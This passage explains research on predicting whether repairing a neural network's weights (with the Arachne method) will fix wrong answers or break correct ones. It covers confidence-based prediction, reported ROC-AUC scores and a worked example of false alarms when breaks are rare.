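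Repair can take hours, so a developer would like to know beforehand whether it is worth trying. In *An Initial Analysis of Repair and Side-effect Prediction for Neural Networks* (2023), Ishimoto, Matsui and colleagues trained models to predict, for each input, whether Arachne would correct a wrong answer or break a right one. They later extended the approach to more methods and datasets in *Repairs and Breaks Prediction for Deep Neural Networks*. The models base their predictions on how confident or ambiguous the original network's output was.

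Confidence is a sensible clue to which answers a repair might break, because a small change to the weights can more easily overturn an answer that scored only slightly above the alternatives. Srivastava and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained two credit-risk models on the same data. The answers that only one model got right tended to have low confidence, although some had high confidence.

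On three datasets, Ishimoto and colleagues predicted breaks much better than repairs, with average ROC-AUCs of 0.931 and 0.768 respectively. The first figure means that, 93.1% of the time, a randomly chosen answer that breaks receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen one that survives. Guessing would score 0.5.

Even a good predictor raises many false alarms when breaks are rare. Suppose a repair breaks 100 of 10,000 correct answers, and a predictor flags 90 of those along with 10% of the answers that survive. It then flags 1,080 answers, of which about 8% break. The flags are too imprecise to identify individual errors, but they could still help a developer choose test inputs, since checking about a tenth of the answers would uncover 90% of the breaks.
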